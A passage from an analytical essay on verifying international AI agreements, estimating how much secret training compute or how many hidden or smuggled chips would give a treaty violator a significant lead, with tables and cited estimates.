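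The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model and reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But Tom Quinn reported for the news site Digit that AISI could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. A seven-month lead on benchmarks may therefore have meant much less against a careful opponent. Parties to a treaty would find such a judgement even harder, because they would be arguing about a secret model that only the violator had tested.

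Nitze's argument that the Soviets could not test hidden missiles does not apply well to cyber weapons. A violator could test attacks on its own copies of commercial software without anyone outside noticing. It would have more trouble building an accurate copy of a rival's military network, so its secret preparations would be most reliable against civilian targets.

A lead in cyberattack also fades quickly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured the gap for GLM-5.3, another Chinese open-weight model. In July 2026, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had broadly held since July.

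A model half a year behind the best models can still do damage. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Both parties to a cap could already build such attacks with models anyone can download, so a somewhat better secret model would add little against poorly maintained software. The secret model would be significant if it could break into defended systems that other models could not.

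### Leads that grow

Unlike a hidden missile, a model that speeds up AI research helps build its successor, so a small lead could grow.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evaluators thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the speedup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to three times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

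If a violator progresses at *s* times its rival's pace, its lead grows by *s* − 1 months every month. To build a six-month lead, it needs six months at twice the pace, three months at three times the pace, and 20 months at 1.3 times the pace. The uncertainty in METR's estimate therefore greatly affects how long a violation would have to stay hidden to become significant.

A secret laboratory might not achieve such speed, because research also takes computing power for experiments. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of each. Ideas also get harder to find over time. Cotra estimates, very tentatively, that doubling the overall pace of progress takes about ten times as much effective labour.

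Under the same model, a hidden programme with a tenth of its rival's experimental compute would need ten times the labour just to make discoveries at the same rate. AI assistants could supply that labour, but a rival with equally good assistants would speed up too. The hidden programme would pull ahead only if its assistants were much better, or if the rival had agreed to stop doing research.

Current models may also be weaker at the parts of research that matter most. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Still, a small violation could do the most harm on this measure, because it is the only one where an early advantage helps produce further gains.

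### How many copies each side can run

The owner of a finished model can copy it freely but needs chips to run each copy. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If both countries had the same model and devoted the same share of their chips to it, the United States could run about seven copies for every one China could run. The real ratio could be quite different, because chips of equal raw speed vary a lot in how efficiently they run models.

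Extra copies of a model help most when the work divides easily, as when searching a large body of code for flaws. A country with many chips and a slightly worse model might therefore find more flaws than a country with the best model and few chips. Extra copies help much less with a single long task. METR notes that a thousand one-hour arithmetic problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than one long task. If a model cannot manage a 27-hour project, a thousand copies may all fail.

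A violator can gain only a limited amount from a secret training run alone. With few hidden chips, it could use the new model for a handful of important jobs, such as breaking into particular networks. To use the model across a whole research programme, it would need many more chips, probably including some declared ones, and monitors might notice the change in how those were used.

### A small hidden programme when others have stopped

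In the nuclear case, a hidden warhead mattered more as permitted arsenals shrank. The same is true of a hidden training run.

The significance of a secret training run of 10^25 FLOP would depend on the agreement in force. If both sides were openly training models with 10^27 FLOP under a warning agreement, the secret model would have a hundredth of the compute of models its owner could use legally, so it would hardly be worth the risk of hiding it. Under a balance-preserving cap of 10^25, it would be one more model of a size both sides already have. Under a halt at 10^24, it would be ten times the size of the largest legal run.

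A world that had halted AI development would differ from a world without nuclear weapons because existing models would remain. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using them, so a hidden programme would have to surpass today's best models to lead the world. But those models would no longer be improving, which would make them easier to overtake. A programme two years behind the leaders and advancing at the same pace would never catch up while they continued, but it would draw level two years after they stopped.

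Scher and colleagues would therefore watch for very small programmes. They would forbid anyone to keep more than about 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) together outside monitored facilities. That many chips would not matter to a warning agreement between countries that both openly ran data centres thousands of times larger.

### Whether anything could blunt a rival's lead

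American officials could accept the risk of Russian cheating because their submarines would survive it. A state that falls behind in AI might have similar protections, including submarines. If it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons, a rival whose models are six months better cannot safely attack it. This protection would weaken if better AI helped the rival find submarines or disrupt the orders to fire. Scher and colleagues list capabilities that undermine deterrence among the risks of advanced AI. Nuclear retaliation would also not be a believable threat against lesser harms, such as stolen secrets or a lost market.

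Cyber defence might also reduce the advantage of a lead. Project Glasswing gave defenders Mythos Preview before attackers could use it, and the curl result suggests that even a much better model would find few flaws in well-audited software. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes the wave of critical flaws that became known in October 2026. The wave strained the people who respond to cyberattacks but also brought more people and money into patching, which Lambert took as a sign that the system was working.

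But submarines protect their owner even if the owner never learns that the other side has cheated. Software defences are less dependable, because a defender has to find each flaw before the attacker uses it. The Firefox experiment also showed that publishing a fix can help attackers until users install it.

A large AI programme permitted by an agreement resembles the stored warheads that the United States could load onto its missiles, because both allow a state to respond to a violation. A state with plenty of chips and experienced researchers could match a rival's secret advance fairly soon after discovering it. Catching up this way would work well under a warning agreement, where the researchers would already be training large models. It would work less well under a strict cap, and badly under a halt that had stopped the research and left the chips monitored.

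Daley doubts that AI agreements would closely resemble nuclear ones. Some arms control agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and an AI race that could end in a durable monopoly may offer no comparable basis for restraint. The public record so far does not show a monopoly forming. Raschka found that several major open-weight models since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind at release. The gap did not steadily widen, though it should have if leads compounded strongly. But followers can study and imitate a model sold to the public, which they could not do with a secret programme, so the record is weak evidence about how long a hidden lead would last.

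A lead of a few months would probably not overturn the balance between two nuclear powers that both had large AI programmes. But nothing protects against the danger that a halt addresses in the way that missile submarines deter a nuclear attack. The threat of retaliation might discourage a government from starting a secret project, but it would not stop a superintelligence that the government could no longer control.

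## How large a secret training run would have to be

Once negotiators had agreed how long a lead must be to matter, they would have to estimate how much training compute a cheater would need to gain it. Two trends allow a rough conversion from lead time to compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Better methods have also reduced the compute needed to reach a given capability. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) cites estimates of this reduction ranging from threefold to 60-fold a year.

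If better methods contribute a factor of *a* each year, a year of progress at the frontier is worth about as much as multiplying compute by 5*a* and changing nothing else. A lead of *L* months is then worth a factor of

(5*a*)^(*L*/12).

To gain a six-month lead, a cheater with the same methods as its rival would need about four times the compute that went into the rival's best model if *a* is 3, and about 17 times if *a* is 60.

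That model may already be very large. In July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, probably used about twice as much. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, cites a *New York Times* figure of nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations.

OpenAI's statements about its chips make this figure plausible. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company used more than 100,000 GPUs, the usual type of AI chip, at a site in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model* identifies them as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s at 16-bit precision. At 40 per cent of full speed, 100,000 of them would perform 10^27 FLOP in just under four months.

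A six-month lead over GPT-6 Astra would therefore take at least 4 × 10^27 FLOP. PC Gamer also reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online, and a cluster of that size would need about another four months for the run. To hide such a run under a warning agreement, a government would have to hide one of the largest data centres in the world.

A cap could greatly reduce the compute needed to cheat. If the rival's best model were trained with 10^25 FLOP, the same lead would require about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which 10,000 H100-equivalents could supply in four months.

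### Chips, time and FLOP

These conversions all use one formula:

training compute = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation, the share of full speed that a run achieves, is again 40 per cent here, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Take 10,000 H100-equivalents, each performing 10^15 operations per second, and run them for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The result is

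10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

The following times use the same speed and utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
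| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |

If the owner of a secret cluster has scattered the chips or connected them badly, utilisation could fall to 20 per cent, which would double every figure. The owner would also need computing time for experiments before the main run.

Scher and colleagues would leave sets of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. MIRI, the Californian research institute where they work, estimates that such a set would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, much less than five years. According to the draft treaty's notes, the estimate assumes 8-bit precision at 50 per cent utilisation. An H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so matching this time at 16-bit precision would require all 16 chips to run at full speed for two years, which no real training run achieves. Scher and colleagues call their assumptions "realistic but optimistic",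 and the figure is best read as the time a skilled cheater would need.

The draft treaty counts operations either in the format used or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever gives the higher total, so a developer could not halve the count by switching to 8-bit numbers. The switch could still let a secret run finish in half the time, if the model learned as well from the less precise arithmetic.

Very long runs have usually been a bad idea for companies. While one company spends three years on a run, a competitor can start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. Even so, Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training. Under a halt, a secret laboratory would have fewer competitors, so it could train for longer. Its main reason to hurry would be the risk of discovery.

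A developer that declares a run gives inspectors a second way to calculate its size. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, recommends that developers report one estimate based on hardware and another based on the size of the model and its training data. For example, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which should take nearly six months on 1,000 H100-equivalents. If the developer says the run took two months, it either used more chips than it declared or misdescribed the model. Inspectors can't use this check on an undeclared run.

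### The limits that researchers have proposed

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that only four name a compute limit. Those four, all from 2025, are the proposal by Scher and colleagues, a "pause button" plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

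| Proposal or law | Bans training runs above | Imposes oversight or other duties above | Limits computing speed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second |
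| EU AI Act | no ban | 10^25 FLOP | – |
| California's frontier AI law | no ban | 10^26 FLOP | – |

The strictest ban begins at 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the 10^27 FLOP that the two loosest would allow. A limit of 10^27 would not have stopped any training run known in 2025, and GPT-6 Astra has only about reached it. A limit of 10^24 would forbid runs that were already unremarkable when Scher and colleagues wrote, since between 50 and 100 existing models had exceeded it by then. They also propose a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models.

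Limits on speed can constrain a developer more than limits on total compute. Miotti's limit of 10^19 FLOP per second is the full speed of 10,000 H100-equivalents. If the limit applies to the whole training cluster, a run at 40 per cent utilisation would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, which is longer than a developer would wait. In one year it could reach only about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher, so under the same reading a developer could reach 10^27 FLOP in about ten months.

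Regulators use compute thresholds like the European and Californian ones partly to keep their workload manageable, so the thresholds are not purely estimates of how much compute is dangerous. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP because the present one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They would use the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which a regulator could then examine properly. If a better-staffed regulator could handle 50 models, the best threshold would be lower, even though no model had become more dangerous. The threshold for an international ban needs a justification that doesn't depend on how many models a regulator can examine.

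### Why the strictest proposal chose 10^24 FLOP

Because nobody knows how much compute it would take to build a superintelligence, MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. It would stop well short of anywhere the edge might plausibly be, even though this means giving up some useful models.

They also worried that the best models were already getting close. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, and there were anecdotes about AI speeding up work inside the companies. A model that can do AI research by itself would be a particular problem for a halt, because it could keep improving AI methods after human researchers had stopped.

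A training limit that is too low can be raised later, but one that is too high may let someone train a dangerous model before it is lowered, which would be hard to undo. Barnett, who also helped write the proposal, notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model existed, monitors would have to watch very small clusters, and no government could prove to the others that it had deleted every copy.

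The proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP is slightly below the compute used for some near-frontier models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). It was set below them because the treaty was expected to take effect only a year or two after the proposal was written, when better methods would make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

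MIRI openly calls this number a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to produce a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the treaty begins. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would approve each run and check that it used only methods on an approved list. Nobody would check runs below 10^22 FLOP, so MIRI is also betting that no illegally invented method will produce a superintelligence with so little compute.

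A hypothetical example may help explain why someone this uncertain would choose a low limit. Suppose a negotiator divides the range from 10^24 to 10^30 FLOP into six tenfold steps and thinks the compute needed to produce a superintelligence is equally likely to fall in any of them. With a limit of 10^24, no legal run is large enough. With a limit of 10^25, the largest legal run has a one-in-six chance of being large enough, and with a limit of 10^27 the chance is one in two. Each tenfold increase in the limit adds another one-in-six chance. If the risk is human extinction, the benefits of slightly better models seem unlikely to justify even one step.

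### Too strict, or still too lax

But developers have now trained at least one model with about 10^27 FLOP without producing a superintelligence. If methods stay the same, the negotiator should therefore rule out the first three steps and assign the remaining probability to the three steps between 10^27 and 10^30. A limit of 10^27 would then be as safe as a limit of 10^24 seemed before, and much less restrictive.

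I think this is the best argument that the proposed limit is too strict, and it depends heavily on methods staying the same.

If training algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now will match a run of about 9 × 10^24 FLOP today, still far below the compute used for GPT-6 Astra. If they become 60 times as efficient each year, it will match a run of 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP today, closing the whole gap.

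The argument also assumes that today's best models are safe to keep. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help develop a directly harmful one, or if someone could modify it to do so. Some existing models may already meet this definition, given the speedup that METR found at Anthropic. If such help from AI is enough to produce superintelligence, the dangerous amount of compute is at or below what the leading companies now use.

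A reader of MIRI's post raised a more political objection: governments may find a ban at 10^24 FLOP hard to take seriously, because European regulators start paying special attention only at ten times that limit and Californian ones at a hundred times. This is a good reason to doubt that governments would accept the limit soon, but it has little bearing on whether the limit is safe.

A low limit is also harder to enforce. MIRI concedes that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips, and that monitors probably could not reliably find a cluster of 16 chips. MIRI gave this difficulty little weight. That choice makes sense only if small undetected breaches would do little harm, which is the same assumption Nitze made about missiles.

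Another reader thought 10^24 FLOP might be far too high, and that 10^20 could be enough for a superintelligence. A single H100 could perform that much training in about three days at 40 per cent utilisation. By the figure Parekh reports, 10^20 FLOP is only five or six times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-1 in 2018. There is no evidence from models trained with known methods that so little compute would be enough, though Scher and colleagues accept that an approach other than deep learning might need far less than today's. If the reader is right, lowering the limit would not help, because no government could find every chip capable of such a run. The reader therefore argued for a plan that did not depend on enforcing a compute limit.

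Across these views, the dangerous amount of training compute ranges from 10^20 FLOP to more than 10^27, a factor of more than ten million. By comparison, American agencies' estimates of the Soviet SS-20 force differed by a factor of about two.

### Why the limit is not the significance threshold

A limit chosen to stay far from danger is deliberately set at a level where training runs pose little risk. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, a cheater could complete a run at twice the proposed limit in about two months. Using 2025 methods, the resulting model would probably be weaker than DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and which anyone can download.

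A cheater using the same methods as GPT-6 Astra would need about 10^27 FLOP to match it, a thousand times the proposed halt's limit. In the hypothetical missile treaty, which allowed 500 launchers, exceeding the limit by 10% was militarily significant. The halt has a much wider margin, at least at first, so monitors could miss many small breaches without missing a significant one.

When a party breaks the treaty openly, in a known data centre, the margin can be measured in time. Jaeho Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated how many such runs the largest site could complete in a month. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so at 20 runs a month the site could pass 10^24 in less than two hours, before any government could meet to discuss it. But it would need about two and a half months to reach 10^27. If the significance threshold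 is at least that high, the other parties have those months to respond.

A cap set near the frontier leaves a much narrower margin. Suppose both sides may train with up to 10^27 FLOP and one secretly uses twice as much. By the conversion at the start of this section, doubling compute is equivalent to between six weeks and three months of progress. The cheater might not gain a decisive advantage, but its model would be better than any legal one. A run at four times the limit might be a significant violation, so monitors would have to measure large runs fairly accurately, whereas under the stricter halt they would mainly have to detect them.

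Barnett says any training limit must meet two conditions: advanced models must require clusters large enough to monitor, and models that developers can train below the limit must not be dangerous. If the second condition fails, the significance threshold has fallen below the treaty limit. A developer could then cause the disaster the treaty was meant to prevent while complying with it, and even perfect verification would not reveal a violation.

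### What scaling laws can predict

Scaling laws seem to offer a way to locate the significance threshold without waiting for a disaster. They are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that relate a model's performance to the compute used to train it. Performance here means loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. In the version that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, loss is roughly proportional to

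*C*^(−0.05),

where *C* is training compute. Doubling compute lowers the loss by about 3 per cent, a tenfold increase lowers it by 11 per cent, and an increase from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP lowers it by 29 per cent. Companies use formulas of this kind to predict from small experiments how well an expensive model will turn out.

The formula describes a smooth curve, with no point at which the model suddenly becomes dangerous, so someone has to estimate what a 3 per cent lower loss would let the model do. MIRI mentions attempts to do this from how hard it is to tell a model's output from a person's, and from how compute or loss relates to scores on standard tests. The second approach works only if the tests resemble the real tasks that worry negotiators, and such tests are notoriously hard to design well.

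Training compute also predicts performance less well as the measure of performance gets more specific. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models on which larger training runs clearly go with lower loss. Compute is a weaker guide to average scores across many tasks, and an unreliable one to performance on any single task. But a defence ministry would probably care most about single tasks, such as breaking into a defended network. Two models with the same training compute could differ greatly at such a task, partly because their developers refined them differently after the main training.

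Scaling laws are more useful for checking declarations. When a developer discloses too little about a language model, Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute from its test scores. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Treaty inspectors could do the same with any model a country released or let them test. An unusually good model might be evidence of a hidden run, or it might come from better methods. Inspectors would have no scores to examine if a country kept its secret model to itself.

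The formulas also assume that methods and data quality stay the same. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible during a halt if progress on both had effectively stopped. Such predictions would be more reliable for developers who kept to the approved methods than for a secret laboratory, which could use any method its researchers found.

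## How many diverted or hidden chips would matter

A secret training run needs chips, so monitors could try to account for every advanced AI chip in the world and treat any shortfall as a possible violation. Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts of plutonium at civil plants, comparing what came in with what went out and what remains.

Epoch AI compiles the nearest public equivalent for AI from company reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage. Koopmanschap and Barten use its world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to a particular company. Another 1.12 million had gone to Chinese buyers, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They call the units chips, but the figures match Epoch AI's totals for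 H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

Most of the stock is easy to trace because five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71 per cent of it. The rest is harder to trace because its owners include dozens of smaller cloud companies, state-backed projects and national laboratories.

An inspector cannot locate chips from their owner's name alone. Epoch AI has located facilities holding only 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large ones. Many chips are not yet in a working data centre. Allowing three months between sale and use, Epoch AI estimates that computing power equal to about 16 million H100s was in operation at the end of 2025. An inspector who counted only working machines would have been four million H100-equivalents short of the total, even if no one had cheated.

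The stock has also grown a great deal since then. Broadcom alone shipped 2 million of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the total should reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. If about 5 per cent is still unaccounted for then, that would be some 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

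### Small errors in a large stock

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 791,000 H100 and H200 chips in the third quarter of 2024, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 676,000 to 930,000. That is a good estimate for an outsider to make, but its two ends differ by 254,000 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, that many chips running for 114 days would perform

254,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 9.85 × 10^6 ≈ 10^27 FLOP,

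which is about the training compute of GPT-6 Astra. The uncertainty about one product in one quarter, equal to 1.3 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025, could therefore conceal enough chips for one of the largest training runs ever.

Monitors also need a more accurate count as the stock of chips grows. To rule out 250,000 hidden H100-equivalents, a count of 20 million had to be correct to within about 1.2 per cent. A count of 50 million has to be correct to within 0.5 per cent, although the secret run is no larger.

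Treaty inspectors could do better than Epoch AI if they had factory records. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored building. If that worked, they would only have to find chips already hidden when the agreement began. Like the hidden SS-20s, these would lose value over time, as some failed and newer chips outpaced the rest.

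Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips from its totals, which matters little for studying the industry because most chips are recent. Under an agreement, however, a government could hide working chips by declaring them scrapped, so inspectors would have to see the remains.

The public figures are also weakest for chips made in China. Epoch AI's interval for Huawei's Ascend 910C in the first quarter of 2024 runs from 6,250 to 25,000, and comes with a note not to take it too literally. That is a fourfold range, compared with about 1.4-fold for Nvidia's H100 and H200. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, but a Chinese violator could probably hide them more easily than imported ones, because no foreign seller has a record of them.

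### Chips smuggled to China

Smuggling under American export controls has shown how many chips can go missing. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and smugglers have evaded the restrictions ever since.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The researchers simulated one route in which shell companies buy small lots from resellers in other countries, and another in which cloud companies acting as fronts buy large quantities directly and ship some of them on. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they considered these data patchy and probably unreliable.

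Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One of the two calculations behind this estimate starts from public allegations covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounted these for false claims and for chips that never reached China, then scaled them up on the assumption that investigators had detected between 10 and 80 per cent of the trade. This gave a median of about 530,000.

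The other calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each moving between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. After it allowed for buyers who avoided the market, the median for both years came to about 700,000 chips. The two results agree, which is somewhat reassuring, though they share some of the same cases.

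Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged computing power. American prosecutors have charged several employees of Supermicro, a server maker, over the diversion of $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. The indictment explicitly specifies only $510 million worth as having reached China, but prosecutors also allege that most of the servers were diverted there. In the other case, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Both cases rest largely on allegations that no court has tested.

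A September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* takes a different approach, comparing Chinese and Malaysian customs records of the server trade between the two countries in 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, probably including some from the cases above.

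The median estimate of smuggled chips would be about a third of China's total computing power, legal and smuggled combined. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would outnumber legal ones. The legal total is also uncertain, and the Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that data on Chinese systems are lower bounds. A data centre with all 660,000 H100-equivalents would have eight times the 81,000 that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* attributes to a large Chinese data centre, and more than half the roughly 1.2 million at the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

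For a treaty, the uncertainty in the estimate matters as much as its central value. After years of work by prosecutors, journalists and analysts, the range is still 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, which is more computing power than Colossus 2 contains.

Monitoring under a treaty might be better than the current enforcement of export controls. Reselling controlled chips is legal in China, whereas a party to a treaty would have promised to stop it. The American agency that enforces export controls has also had little money. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made more than twice the agency's annual enforcement budget on three deals. But the smugglers were private businesses that had to advertise for customers. A government hiding its own chips would not need to advertise and could order its customs officers to help.

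### How much extra computing power is worth

Chip prices under export controls also provide some evidence of what a country gains from more chips. Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so some Chinese buyers evidently value them highly. But CNAS cites a September 2024 *Financial Times* report that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

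Until recently, Chinese companies could rent chips in other countries instead of smuggling them. The smuggling estimates leave out these rentals because they were generally legal. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents of computing power were available to rent worldwide at the end of 2025. That is an upper limit on what Chinese companies could have rented, and about eight times what China had acquired legally.

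The United States has moved to close this route. Since 19 November 2026, it has required a licence for advanced chips meant for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. *The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access to such chips entirely.

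If the forecast is right, Moonshot would be working at about half its present pace. In Cotra's square-root model, a laboratory's pace of discovery halves when it loses three-quarters of its computing power for experiments. A laboratory working at half speed would fall six months further behind its rivals each year. By this reasoning, rented chips could give whoever has them a lead of military interest.

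This is weak evidence for setting a threshold. Moonshot has an interest in how officials see the rule, and the forecast assumes a complete loss of access, although the rule allows licences. A company can also release models less often and improve each one more. Without knowing how many chips Moonshot rents, nobody can convert the delay into months per thousand chips.

Governments have also disagreed about the value of extra chips. Janet Egan of CNAS told TIME that limited access to advanced chips had been "the primary constraint on China’s AI progress". The think tank CFR calculated that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Yet when the United States made H200 sales possible, Chinese customs officials reportedly blocked the chips at first. Beijing may have wanted to protect Huawei's market or doubted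 that the supply would last, but either way it was evidently willing to give up some computing power for other goals.

Chinese laboratories' results also suggest that a model's capability does not depend on computing power alone. China has about a seventh of America's computing power, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the best public American model. That gap might be wider if Chinese laboratories could not rent American chips or learn from American models, so it does not show how a secret programme would fare without either.

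### Hidden chips for a large training run

The number of hidden chips that would matter depends on what they are used for. The violator could train one large model, run many research experiments, or run copies of an existing model.

The number of chips needed for a single training run depends on the compute the run requires and the time available. The table below assumes 40 per cent utilisation and a single well-connected cluster.

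| Agreement | Secret training run | Time | H100-equivalents needed | Share of end-2025 stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 4 months | 960,000 | 5% |
| Cap at 10^25 FLOP | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 4 months | 10,000 | 0.05% |
| Halt at 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 4 months | 240,000 | 1.2% |
| Halt at 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 2 years | 40,000 | 0.2% |

In the first two rows, the violator gains a lead of at most six months. In the last two, it matches GPT-6 Astra using the same methods, which might or might not be dangerous in itself. Smuggling on the scale of Epoch AI's median estimate would supply enough chips for every run except the first.

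Under the cap, even ordinary smuggling deals involve nearly enough chips to matter. One broker reportedly arranged an order of servers containing 2,400 H100s for a Chinese customer, for $120 million. Those chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in four months, the most the cap would allow anyone to use. Four such orders would supply nearly enough chips for a run at four times the limit.

But smuggled chips arrive in small batches. A vendor told the *New York Times* that companies usually ordered 200 or 300 at a time. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates to its parameters, which is easy over short, fast cables inside a building and much harder between cities. Scattering the chips could therefore double the number needed for the same training run. A government could gather them in one place, but it would have to take them from companies already using them, and the larger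 building would be easier to find by satellite.

Better methods of distributed training, which splits a run among several sites, are weakening this protection. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a state trying to evade a treaty would probably spread its training widely, for instance over sites with 5,000 chips each. Two such sites would have enough chips for the secret run under the cap if the link between them slowed training only slightly. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Even if a search missed every small site, a good account of the chips would still show that 10,000 were missing.

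A violator might also use declared chips for forbidden work without moving them. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centres record what their chips do and show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. The tolerance has to be small here as well. If inspectors could explain 95 per cent of the working time of five million declared chips, the rest would equal 250,000 chips working full time. A violator could use those hours for a large run only if enough connected chips were available at the same time, so inspectors would care whether the unexplained hours coincided.

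### Hidden chips for experiments

Developers also need computing power to test ideas. These experiments can be small and independent, so scattered chips are nearly as useful for running them as chips in one place.

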